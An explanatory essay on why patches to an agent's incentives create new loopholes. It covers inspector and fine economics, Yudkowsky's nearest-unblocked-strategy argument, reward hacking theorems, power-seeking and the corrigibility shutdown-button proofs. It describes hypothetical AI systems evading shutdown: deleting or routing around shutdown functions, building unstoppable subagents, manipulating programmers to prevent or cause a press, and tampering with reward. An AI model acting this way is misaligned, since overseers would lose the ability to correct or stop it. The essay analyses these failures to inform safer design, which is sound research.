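# Why patching an agent's incentives keeps opening new loopholes, and whether design can stop it

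## Patches, loopholes and the regress

A patch is a term, rule or check that a designer adds to an existing objective or rulebook to remove one unwanted incentive. Legislatures patch tax codes, supervisors patch bank capital rules, and engineers patch the objectives of artificial agents. Many patches do what their designers hoped, but some also create a new unwanted incentive. An AI system rewarded for accepting shutdown may gain by provoking the shutdown, and a worker who faces a fine for cheating may gain by bribing or intimidating the inspector. The designer can patch the new incentive too, but that patch may create another.

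### Objectives, incentives and expected value

An agent is a person, firm, computer program or anything else that chooses actions to further an objective. The objective is whatever the agent tries to get more of, such as wages, profit or points. An agent's baseline objective is the one its designer or employer gave it before any patch.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) describes incentives as secondary objectives that an agent's goal and environment jointly induce. In one of its examples, a program that learns to play the video game Pong has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, though nobody wrote that aim into the program. Because incentives follow partly from the objective, changing one term of the objective can alter several incentives at once, including some that the designer never listed.

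When outcomes are uncertain, an agent can compare actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-four chance of losing 8, for example, is an expected loss of 2. The calculations below assume an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected value, though real people also dislike risk and some have scruples.

### Displacement and second-order loopholes

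Displacement happens when a patch blocks one route but leaves the incentive in place, so the agent takes the next-best route. In *Detection Avoidance*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2006) gives the example of a government that limits the size of fishing boats to reduce the catch. The fishermen still want the fish, so they use better equipment. Arbital's online reference entry *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the equivalent in AI safety, where a penalty rules out one action and the best remaining action is a similar one that the penalty does not cover.

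Displacement is common enough to have its own literature in criminology, but it is not inevitable. CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, a review from a British centre for security research, distinguishes six types of displacement and defines an opposite effect, "diffusion of benefit", in which crime falls at nearby places and times that the measure did not target. A change in behaviour in response to a rule also does not always count against the rule. *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that sanctions give people both an incentive to change what they do and guidance on how to change it, and that sometimes the change is simply deterrence.

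A patch that rewards an agent can also give it an incentive to seek the reward. Suppose a factory wants staff to stop hiding machine faults, and offers a bonus of 2 for each fault they report. If the effort and risk of loosening a bolt offset 1 of that bonus, a worker who loosens a bolt and reports it still gains 1. Before the bonus, nobody had a reason to touch the bolts. The reward for accepting shutdown can likewise give an agent a reason to cause its own shutdown.

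Most patches also rely on a check, such as an auditor, a sensor or a definition that somebody has to apply. Once the agent's reward depends on the result, the agent has a reason to influence it. Reward tampering, in which an AI system earns high reward by interfering with the process that computes it, involves this kind of incentive.

A second-order loophole is an unwanted incentive that the patch creates. Examples are the incentives to loosen bolts for the bonus and to work on the inspector to escape a fine. A simple test is whether the act would have gained the agent anything without the patch. Loosening a bolt would have earned nothing, but the fishermen's better equipment would have caught more fish even under the old rules, so it is not a second-order loophole. The distinction matters because a designer who sees only displacement will look for more routes to block, when the trouble may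 lie in the patch itself.

### The inspector

A worker can do a job honestly, cheat, or quit. Honest work is worth 5 to the worker, cheating 8 and quitting 3, so the worker cheats. As a patch, the employer adds an inspector who catches cheating 75% of the time and a fine of 6 for anyone caught. The expected fine is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, which lowers the value of cheating to 3.5 and makes honest work the best option.

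However, the worker has a fourth option, which is to cut the chance of detection from 75% to 10% at a cost of 1, perhaps by befriending the inspector or learning the timetable of visits. Before the fine this was pointless, because it lowered the payoff from cheating from 8 to 7. With the fine, cheating this way gives 8 − 1 − 0.6 = 6.4, which beats honest work at 5. The worker therefore keeps cheating, and the inspector also becomes unreliable.

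The fine does more than displace cheating, because it creates a new incentive to influence the inspector. Cheating with a tame inspector was already worth more than honest work before the fine, but a cheat had no reason to influence the inspector, since spending 1 on doing so lowered the cheat's payoff by 1. After the fine, the same spending raises that payoff by 2.9, from 3.5 to 6.4.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this idea. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if its ability to influence that variable affects the agent's expected utility. Such an incentive is possible only if a causal chain runs from the agent's decision, through the variable, to its utility. The fine completed this chain, because before it the inspector's conclusions had no effect on the worker's payoff.

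### Raising the fine

The obvious response is to raise the fine, F. This would work if the inspector never fined honest workers by mistake, because influencing the inspector is worth 7 − 0.1F, which drops below the 5 from honest work once F passes 20. Suppose, however, that the inspector wrongly fines honest workers 5% of the time, and that they cannot buy protection against these errors. Honest work is then worth 5 − 0.05F, and the four options compare as follows.

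| Fine (F) | Honest work | Plain cheating | Cheating and influencing the inspector | Quitting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 3 | Plain cheating |
| 6 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 3 | Influencing |
| 20 | 4 | −7 | 5 | 3 | Influencing |
| 40 | 3 | −22 | 3 | 3 | Three-way tie |
| 60 | 2 | −37 | 1 | 3 | Quitting |

The worker does best by plain cheating when the fine is below about 1.54, by influencing the inspector when it is between that and 40, and by quitting when it is above 40. No fine makes honesty strictly best, though at exactly 40 it ties with influencing the inspector and quitting.

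A worker who cheats and influences the inspector is 2 better off than an honest one before any fines, and pays fines only five percentage points more often, so it takes a fine of 40 to cancel the advantage. But a fine of 40 also costs the honest worker 2 in expectation, which is the whole advantage of honest work over quitting. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, state the general rule that a person breaks the law when the gain exceeds the difference between the expected fine for breaking it and the expected fine for keeping it. Wrongful acquittals and wrongful convictions both shrink that difference, and wrongful convictions also drive people out of the activity.

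Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the best fine is the highest possible one, because a high fine with few inspections can deter as well as a low fine with many, at less cost. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) showed that the highest fine is not always best when offenders can spend resources on avoiding being caught. *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) identified conditions under which heavier punishment leads to more crime.

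Improving the inspector can make honesty the best option when raising the fine cannot. If wrongful fines fall from 5% to 2%, every fine between 25 and 100 makes honesty strictly best. At a fine of 30, honest work gives 4.4, influencing the inspector 4 and quitting 3. The employer could instead protect the inspector, so that a cheat who tries to influence the inspection still has a 20% chance of being caught. Fines between about 13.3 and 40 then work, even with wrongful fines at 5%. With error rates in this range, a workable fine exists exactly when an honest worker's chance of being fined is less than half that of a cheat who influences the inspector. In the original numbers, 5% is exactly half of 10%, so the three options give the same payoff at a single fine.

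### The regress, and how it might end

A regress is a sequence in which each patch calls for another patch. In the example with the fine of 6, ignoring wrongful fines, the employer could hire a second inspector to watch the first. This second inspector catches interference half the time, and the fine for it is 4. The worker's payoff from influencing the first inspector drops from 6.4 to 4.4, so honesty is again the better choice. But if the worker can make the second inspector inattentive for another 0.5, cutting the chance of the second fine to 5%, the payoff rises to 6.4 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 5.7 and the worker goes back to cheating.

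Sanchirico calls the general form of this the detection avoidance principle, by which punishing an activity encourages those who still engage in it to put more effort into hiding it. Punishing the hiding then encourages them to hide that too, and the result is an "infinite regress". Sanchirico argues that offenders add a layer of concealment only when the authorities punish the one before it, so covering up the cover-up of a cover-up is less far-fetched than it may seem. If officials can recognise and punish a third layer, offenders can recognise it too, and will have a reason to conceal it.

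Punishing every layer of concealment equally does not obviously help. In Sanchirico's illustration, the fine for any act of concealment rises from $400,000 to $1,000,000, so each percentage point of risk costs the offender $10,000 in expected fines instead of $4,000. Suppose $1,000 of effort spent hiding the first cover-up lowers the risk of punishment for that cover-up by two points but adds one point of risk for the new act of concealment. The higher fine then raises the benefit of that effort by $12,000 and its cost by only $6,000. Fines that rise with each layer would work in theory, but a court would have to determine which layer each act belonged to.

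Sanchirico acknowledges a gap in this argument. A penalty for covering up also reduces the amount of covering up, which leaves less to hide. This indirect effect may outweigh the direct one, and theory alone cannot settle which is larger. Theory does, however, support a distinction between such penalties and procedures that make concealment less productive, such as encouraging employees to keep their own copies of documents their employer might destroy. These procedures do not punish being found out, so they give nobody an extra reason to hide the concealment. Protecting the inspector in the example above is another such procedure.

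Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for the theory of how to design economic rules, considered the oldest form of this worry in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He agreed that an endless chain of corrupt guards is logically possible but denied that it is inevitable. Some enforcement needs no guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of a car leaving by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption below, and three guards can stand in a circle, each watching another, though this works only if the watching is effective. These are observations about how such chains sometimes end. Similarly, Arbital's *Patch resistance* uses its term to warn that simple fixes will probably make a problem reappear somewhere else, which is a weaker claim than saying that the problem has no solution.

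### Closed by design

An incentive problem is closed by design when someone has shown, under stated assumptions, that no unwanted incentive of that kind remains. The inspector problem meets this standard with wrongful fines at 2% and a fine of 30, because honest work then beats every other option on the list, assuming the list is complete, the probabilities are right and the worker maximises expected value.

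The first of those provisos is the one that tends to fail. Hurwicz distinguishes the game that rule-makers want people to play, which contains only legal moves, from the "true game", which contains every move people can make. He argues that enforcement succeeds when illegal moves in the true game are less attractive than legal ones. The employer who first set the fine at 6 had reasoned correctly about three moves, but the worker had a fourth. In this example, closure also requires paying for a more accurate or better protected inspector. It covers only the kind of incentive in the demonstration, so a scheme that removes every reason to influence the inspector may leave displacement unchanged.

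### What each kind of evidence can establish

An informal argument can explain why we should expect patches to fail in a certain way and where to look for the failure, but it can't establish how often the failure occurs. A mathematical proof is stronger because it can establish that a loophole must exist, or cannot exist, for every agent that satisfies its assumptions. Researchers would still have to check whether any real agent satisfies them.

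Causal analysis uses a diagram of the agent's decisions, the things they affect and the agent's objective to identify which things the agent might benefit from influencing. It uses no numbers, so it cannot compare the strength of incentives, a limitation Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper. The diagram for the inspector would be the same at a fine of 6, where influencing is the better choice for the agent, and in the repaired version, where honesty is. The analyst also has to know the causal structure already.

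In a simulation, researchers can add one patch at a time to a program in an artificial world while holding everything else fixed. This can show that a loophole arises and that an optimising agent finds it, but only in the world the researchers built. Experiments on trained AI models can show whether real systems, which may not maximise anything very consistently, find and use such loopholes, but only for the models and training methods tested.

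Case histories cover people and firms with real money at stake, sometimes over decades. But lawmakers rarely change one thing at a time, so a new scheme that appears after a reform may have other causes. Natural experiments, in which a rule change affects some firms but not similar ones, reduce that problem. They still concern human institutions, so applying their results to artificial agents requires further argument.

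## The general argument that blocked options get replaced

The fishermen made one substitution when they bought better equipment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI safety, argues that a sufficiently capable AI system would keep making substitutions. The argument is informal, but several theorems from computer science and economics bear on parts of it.

### Nearest unblocked strategy

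Yudkowsky's argument, in Arbital's entry on the subject, starts with an AI system that has an objective U₁. The option that scores highest under U₁, called X₁, is one the designers do not want. They add a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, creating a new objective, U₂. The best available option under U₂ looks acceptable, so the patch seems to have worked. Later the system becomes more capable and can consider more options. One of these, X₂, closely resembles X₁ but falls just outside P₁, and it now scores highest. The designers need a second penalty, P₂, and the cycle starts again.

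Yudkowsky illustrates this with a system built to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. It switches to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on any list, and later to paying humans to administer heroin and advertising the drug so that people take it voluntarily. The programmers penalise each plan in turn. After the last patch, the system goes back to helping landladies. Later, when it is too capable for anyone to edit if it resists, it identifies a new plan to alter human brains so that they produce their own opiates.

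A made-up example shows why the replacement tends to be so similar to the blocked option. Suppose taking out the garbage scores 10 and giving people heroin scores 90. The penalty of 100 lowers heroin's score to −10, so the system takes out the garbage. But an unlisted drug with nearly the same effect might score 88, and the system will choose it as soon as it finds it. A test run right after the patch would miss the problem because the system has not yet found the new drug.

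### Where the argument applies

Yudkowsky gives three preconditions. The system must choose options for their consequences, or run some other search in which whatever favoured X₁ also favours its neighbours. The domain must be rich enough that nobody can be sure they have described all those neighbours. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition. If designers penalise playing in the centre, they can check the whole game and confirm that no other square serves the same purpose. Chess is too large for people to identify every good move, but it does not meet the third condition, because the rules define winning exactly. Programmers can make winning the objective without penalising particular bad moves.

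Arbital's companion entry, *Patch resistance*, traces stubborn problems of this kind to two sources. One is that some things, such as staying switched on, help with almost any objective. In its example, programmers give a system a shutdown function, which the system deletes. When they penalise deletion, it writes a function that restarts it after shutdown. When they penalise running after shutdown, it builds a subagent, another system that will carry on its work.

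The other source is that human values are too complicated for any simple rule to capture. Arbital compares this with early attempts to express everyday reasoning in formal logic. A ringing burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers had no good way to represent causes, so they wrote one special case after another. The patching stopped once somebody developed causal models, which handle such examples compactly. The comparison suggests that endless patching can be a sign of the wrong representation.

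Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this in a discussion beneath the first entry but drew a narrower conclusion. He thought the argument counted against building a system that maximises an explicitly defined goal, which sensible designers would probably avoid anyway. If designers cannot define what they want, they need a system that does not maximise a definition. One candidate was an "approval agent", which does what its human overseer would approve of.

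Yudkowsky replied that approval agents would probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options, once somebody worked out their design in detail. He also offered to make the preconditions explicit in the entry. The two therefore agreed about what happens when the preconditions hold but disagreed, without either giving evidence, about how many advanced systems would meet the first one.

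Yudkowsky suggested having a system choose from approved categories of action, instead of from everything except a list of banned ones. This removes the second precondition by shrinking the domain, but the system also loses any good option that nobody thought to approve.

### From displacement to a second-order loophole

Most of the moves in the happiness story are displacement. The unlisted drug, for instance, would have scored 88 even without the penalty on heroin. The exception is the plan to build a separate machine to administer the heroin, so that the event will not count as the system's own act. Without the penalty, building that machine would have been wasted effort.

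Yudkowsky's argument does not show that patches generally create incentives like this one. A patch creates such an incentive only if it ties the agent's payoff to something the agent can profitably influence, as with the fine and the inspector.

One anecdote comes from Eurisko, an early program that designed fleets for a naval wargame. Its fleets exploited a rule that let damaged warships trade places with fuel ships in the rear, so the organisers slowed the exchange from 1982. Douglas Lenat, who created Eurisko, reported that the rule changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it didn't reduce the fleet's agility.

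Economics offers a proof for one class of cases. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a contractor who divides attention between a task the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and one that nobody can measure, such as attention to detail. They assumed that:

- the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, not on how it is divided;
- the contractor will do a certain amount of work willingly for a fixed wage;
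- any bonus is proportional to measured performance;
- the job is worthless to the homeowner if the unmeasured task gets no attention.

Under these assumptions, the best contract of this type pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

For example, suppose the job's value is the hours spent on detail multiplied by the hours spent on speed. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to work 10 hours and does not care how they are divided, so the homeowner can ask for five of each and get a value of 25. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the contractor earns more by moving hours from detail to speed, and so spends none on detail. Even if the bonus raises the total to 12 hours, the job's value is 12 × 0 = 0.

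The contractor gained nothing by neglecting detail before the bonus was introduced, so this is a second-order loophole. How far it generalises depends mainly on the first assumption. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply the same reasoning to teachers whose pay depends on test scores, who may stop encouraging curiosity to drill basic skills. But they also show that the case for rewarding the measured skill is stronger if teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach. Another remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another.

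### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can be patched many times and still omit something its designers care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such an omission is harmful in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world as a list of attributes, and the human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A robot maximizes an objective that covers only some of the attributes.

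The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could still convert some of it into something that raises its score. The second theorem gives conditions under which the human's total utility falls below any given level. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to be true when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or requires giving up more. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough.

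Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. However, the system's objective includes only revenue and quality. The squares of the four levels cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose no level can drop below zero, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

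| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Score under the objective | Value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The system helps at first and then does harm. The last 0.14 points of score lower the designers' total by 1.86. Suppose they now patch the objective by adding diversity. The highest score then puts revenue, quality and diversity at about 5.77 each and well-being at zero, for a total of 17.3. This patch is an improvement, partly because well-being cannot fall below zero. Where the theorem's conditions hold and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, omitting a single attribute is enough to make the total arbitrarily low.

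Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that repeated patching can work if designers keep revising the objective so that it always names the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. Each revision then produces an improvement, provided that the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revision. In the example, the designers would name revenue and quality at the start and stop the system when all four levels reached 5.

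These conditions are hard to meet. The designers have to know which attributes matter most at every stage, including attributes they leave out of the objective. If the robot may waste resources, the only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also not interfere with the revisions, but an incentive to interfere might be one of the flaws a designer is trying to patch.

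### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A designer might settle for an incomplete objective as long as it never ranks a worse course of action above a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when this is possible. They compare a true reward with a proxy, the reward the agent receives. A proxy is "hackable" if it ranks two policies (rules for what to do in each situation) in the opposite order from the true reward.

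In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values the two rooms more. If the owner patches the proxy by also rewarding the bedroom, no such reversals remain, as long as the robot has to pick one of the eight possible sets of rooms.

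If the robot can act at random, the patched proxy again ranks some policies in the opposite order from the owner. For example, one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first policy scores 1 under the patched proxy and the second scores 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

The general theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, in which the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the available policies include some policy and all small variations on it, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. This is because a policy's value is a sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. Unless the two rewards' weights imply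 the same trade-offs, some small change in policy raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the policies to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic ones does not avoid this result.

For a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy does exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected a small gap in this second theorem, which fails if the frequencies with which the policies visit states and actions all lie on a single line. It also extended the negative result to agents that have the right reward but a mistaken model of how the world responds. These agents can also rank policies in the wrong order, and for them even a finite list does not guarantee a safe alternative.

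So a patch that doesn't reproduce the true ranking will usually leave some reversal. This doesn't mean that an agent will find the reversal or that the reversal will do serious harm. A robot that maximises the patched cleaning proxy still cleans at least two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy reward and an excellent true reward, which an agent maximising the proxy is unlikely to come across.

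Recent experiments suggest that patching can work quite well in practice. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated patching. In each round they train an agent on the current reward, collect judgments comparing its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and fit a correction to the reward. The method mainly lowers rewards that were too high and leaves the rest unchanged.

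The method was tested on four simulated tasks whose rewards had known faults. In one, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked a motorway on-ramp so that other vehicles could not join. The repaired rewards led to better behaviour than the reference policy in all four tasks, and the method matched or beat every alternative tested. However, the judgments were simulated from the true reward, so they were better informed than human judgments might be.

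Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained agents for longer on the repaired rewards. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and pandemic lockdown tasks. It eventually got worse in a task about giving insulin to diabetic patients, which is what we would expect from Yudkowsky's argument when a search continues after the patching stops. They also prove that, if judgments are noiseless and several other assumptions hold, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once the trained policy stops changing. This rules out a reversal between those two policies, but not among the others.

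### Learning the pattern behind the patches

Designers would not have to anticipate every variant if the agent could work out what the patches had in common. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed this, using the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. The designers forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. Armstrong wants the robot to infer from a few such bans that it should not break any vases, and ideally to infer restrictions quite unlike the ones it has seen. Armstrong also raised the possibility that the robot would learn to manipulate the people issuing the bans.

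A learner that prefers simple rules should learn the right rule about vases, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But the same preference could do harm if a person gives rewards by pressing a button, because "get the button pressed" may be a simpler rule than whatever the person has in mind. Yudkowsky doubts that examples would be enough. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated, and he expects the set of bad ways to make people happy to be complicated too.

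Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, proved a theorem about agents whose training does not generalise at all. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that would have produced its behaviour in training. The agent then reaches a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on, and from which it cannot get back to any state it saw in training. They also assume that rewards are never negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.

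The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that under some goal shutting down is worth 5, once, and the only alternative is a state worth 1 per visit, which the agent can revisit for an expected discounted total of four visits. Shutting down is then worth 5 and carrying on is worth 4. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and carrying on worth 20. Training never covered either state, so the swapped goal fits the training data just as well. With n such revisitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. So among the goals that favour one choice over the other, at least n/(n + 1) favour avoiding shutdown, which is three quarters if n is 3.

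Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all these goals are equally likely. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. Most people would not steal it, because they have learned about theft in general, and the many other things they could do with a snake make no difference. On Krakovna and Kramar's assumption, an agent trained not to steal goats or garden snakes would be no more likely to leave the albino snake alone than to take it. Thorstad cites research indicating that current models learn general concepts and apply them to new cases, though imperfectly.

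This seems right as a criticism of the figure n/(n + 1), which depends entirely on the equal-likelihood assumption. Krakovna and Kramar list that assumption among those they would like later work to relax. But agents can still generalise incorrectly. Krakovna and Kramar mention an agent trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin it had to reach was always at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

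A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an online post about why AI systems may resist correction, went further than Thorstad. The commenter argued that these problems "basically don't matter" for the behaviour of language-model agents, citing Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. This is an informal impression of one generation of models. Yudkowsky predicts the trouble when systems become able to consider new options, so good behaviour at one level of capability is limited evidence about the next.

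Learning general concepts should help most where a patch is too narrow, as with the white vases. It helps less where the agent understands the patch and gains by getting round it, like the worker who knows what inspections are for and befriends the inspector. With such an agent, generalisation helps only if learning from the patches changes the agent's goals as well as its knowledge of what its designers want.

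## Proofs about the shutdown button

Because staying switched on helps with almost any objective, a capable agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the shutdown command. It is a small test case for corrigibility, an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist correction. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues modeled the problem mathematically and proved that a simple patch gives the agent a reason to control the shutdown button, and that a cleverer patch removes this reason but has other serious defects.

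### The three-step model

The model has three steps:

1. The agent takes an action, a₁.
2. The programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The agent observes which, and may observe other things too.
3. The agent takes a second action, a₂.

The agent knows how likely each observation is after each first action. It chooses both actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function, U, which scores every possible course of events.

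The programmers have two utility functions to work with. U_N, the "normal" one, is their first attempt to state their goals, and it may contain mistakes. U_S scores how well the agent shuts down. They want to combine the two into a single function with five properties:

1. It rewards shutting down after a press.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
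4. It gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic to assume the programmers already have U_S. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby. Dismantling the building first would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

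### A fixed payoff for shutting down

The simplest combination scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button, and gives it a fixed score, c, for shutting down after a press. If c is too low, the agent will accept some loss to prevent a press (Theorem 1). If c is too high, it will accept some loss to cause one (Theorem 2).

To prove Theorem 1, compare an ordinary action with a manipulative one, such as deceiving the programmers. If nobody presses, the ordinary action is worth v and the manipulative one v′, which is less than v because manipulation costs something. The probability of no press is q after the ordinary action and q′ after the manipulative one, and q′ is higher. The expected utilities are:

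- ordinary action: qv + (1 − q)c
- manipulative action: q′v′ + (1 − q′)c

Subtracting one from the other shows that manipulation is better whenever c is less than (q′v′ − qv)/(q′ − q). This threshold does not depend on c, so a low enough c always falls below it. The proof of Theorem 2 is the same, except that manipulation now makes a press more likely, which reverses the inequality.

Suppose the ordinary action is worth 10 units of utility if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent can give up 1 unit to lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%.

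| Payoff for shutdown (c) | Ordinary action | Preventing a press | Causing a press | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | Preventing |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Ordinary action |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 | Causing |

The incentive to prevent a press is left over from the baseline objective, U_N, but the incentive to cause one is a second-order loophole, because without the payoff the agent would gain nothing from a press. This second incentive could also be more dangerous, since an agent that cannot reach the button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

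In this example, any c between 7.75 and 10.25 makes the ordinary action best. If manipulation lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. The smaller this loss, the closer c has to be to 10, the value of carrying on. But the programmers may not know that value in advance, and it changes as the agent works. If the agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown and will start to prevent it. After a setback, it will prefer to be shut down and receive c.

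### Utility indifference

One response is to have the payoff adjust itself. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system if it turns against humanity. A clever system would plan to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposed changing the system's utility function so that it values the explosion and its absence equally, which would remove its reason to seize the detonator.

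Soares and colleagues adapt this idea to their model. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. After a press, it is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average value of U_N after action a₁, counting only the cases in which nobody presses the button. This term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the other term subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down.

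The agent still shuts down after the button is pressed (Theorem 3). Because f depends only on the first action, it is fixed by then, and the agent can raise its score only by increasing U_S.

Before a press, the agent's expected utility in the cases where somebody presses is

E[U_S | press; a₁] + E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

This is also what it expects in the cases where nobody presses, so the probability of a press does not affect its choice. The agent ranks its first actions only by E[U_N | no press; a₁] (Theorem 4). In the example above, the ordinary action is now worth 10 and both kinds of manipulation are worth 9, however likely a press is. The agent will not give up even a tiny amount of expected utility to change the odds of a press.

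It also follows that, until someone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like a U_N maximiser that is certain nobody will (Theorem 5), and this behaviour causes the trouble.

### Subagents that nobody can stop

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write the software for its heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop when somebody presses the button, at a penalty of 0.01. U_S is −1,000 if somebody presses the button and the machines keep running, and 0 if they stop.

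If the agent builds unstoppable machines, U_N without a press is 10, so f is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010. After a press, the agent's utility is −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. If it builds stoppable machines, f is 9.99 and its utility after a press is also 9.99. The agent therefore builds the unstoppable ones, and would do so however small the saving and however large the penalty (Theorem 6).

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an online explanation of these results, compares this to a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box the player gets. Before the toss, the attendant changes the amount in the blue box to match the amount in the red box. The player does best by putting all the money in the red box, just as the agent does best by putting all its effort into the case where nobody presses the button.

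The agent skips the stop function because the compensation cancels the penalty that was supposed to change its behaviour. An agent with only U_N would skip it too, so this is not a second-order loophole.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with finding this flaw in Armstrong's original proposal, which also adds an offset to the shutdown utility. When an agent makes a series of decisions, the offset has to be recalculated as its prospects change. If the agent's utility function ignores these recalculations, the agent will disagree with its future self about what to do. If the function includes them, any harm to the agent's performance under U_S raises the offset by the same amount. An agent that can edit its own code would then have no reason to keep its shutdown function. Arbital's rule of thumb is to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function."

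Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of the properties they wanted. A true U_N maximiser would not spend resources on a stop function, so an agent that behaves exactly like one until the button is pressed cannot also take care to keep its subagents stoppable. Somebody has to decide how much the agent should spend on this. Setting no limit is a bad answer, because the agent might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

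### Managing the news

Theorem 4 only rules out the agent giving something up to change how likely a button press is. The agent can still gain by changing which events a press coincides with, so it can have a reason to prevent or cause a press even though the theorem seems to rule this out.

Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, in which case its expected utility is 5. Or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays untouched only when the coin lands heads, so:

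- watching: E[U_N | no press] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- building the arm: E[U_N | no press] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10

The agent builds the arm. The coin is still fair, but when it lands tails, the agent shuts itself down and receives compensation based on a world where the coin landed heads. This is a second-order loophole because an agent with only U_N would have gained nothing by building the arm.

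The patch gives the agent reasons to prevent presses as well as to cause them. If somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads, E[U_N | no press] is 0, and the agent can raise it to 5 by removing the arm.

Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news", a phrase that the philosopher David Lewis used to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, even if the action does nothing to cause the good outcome.

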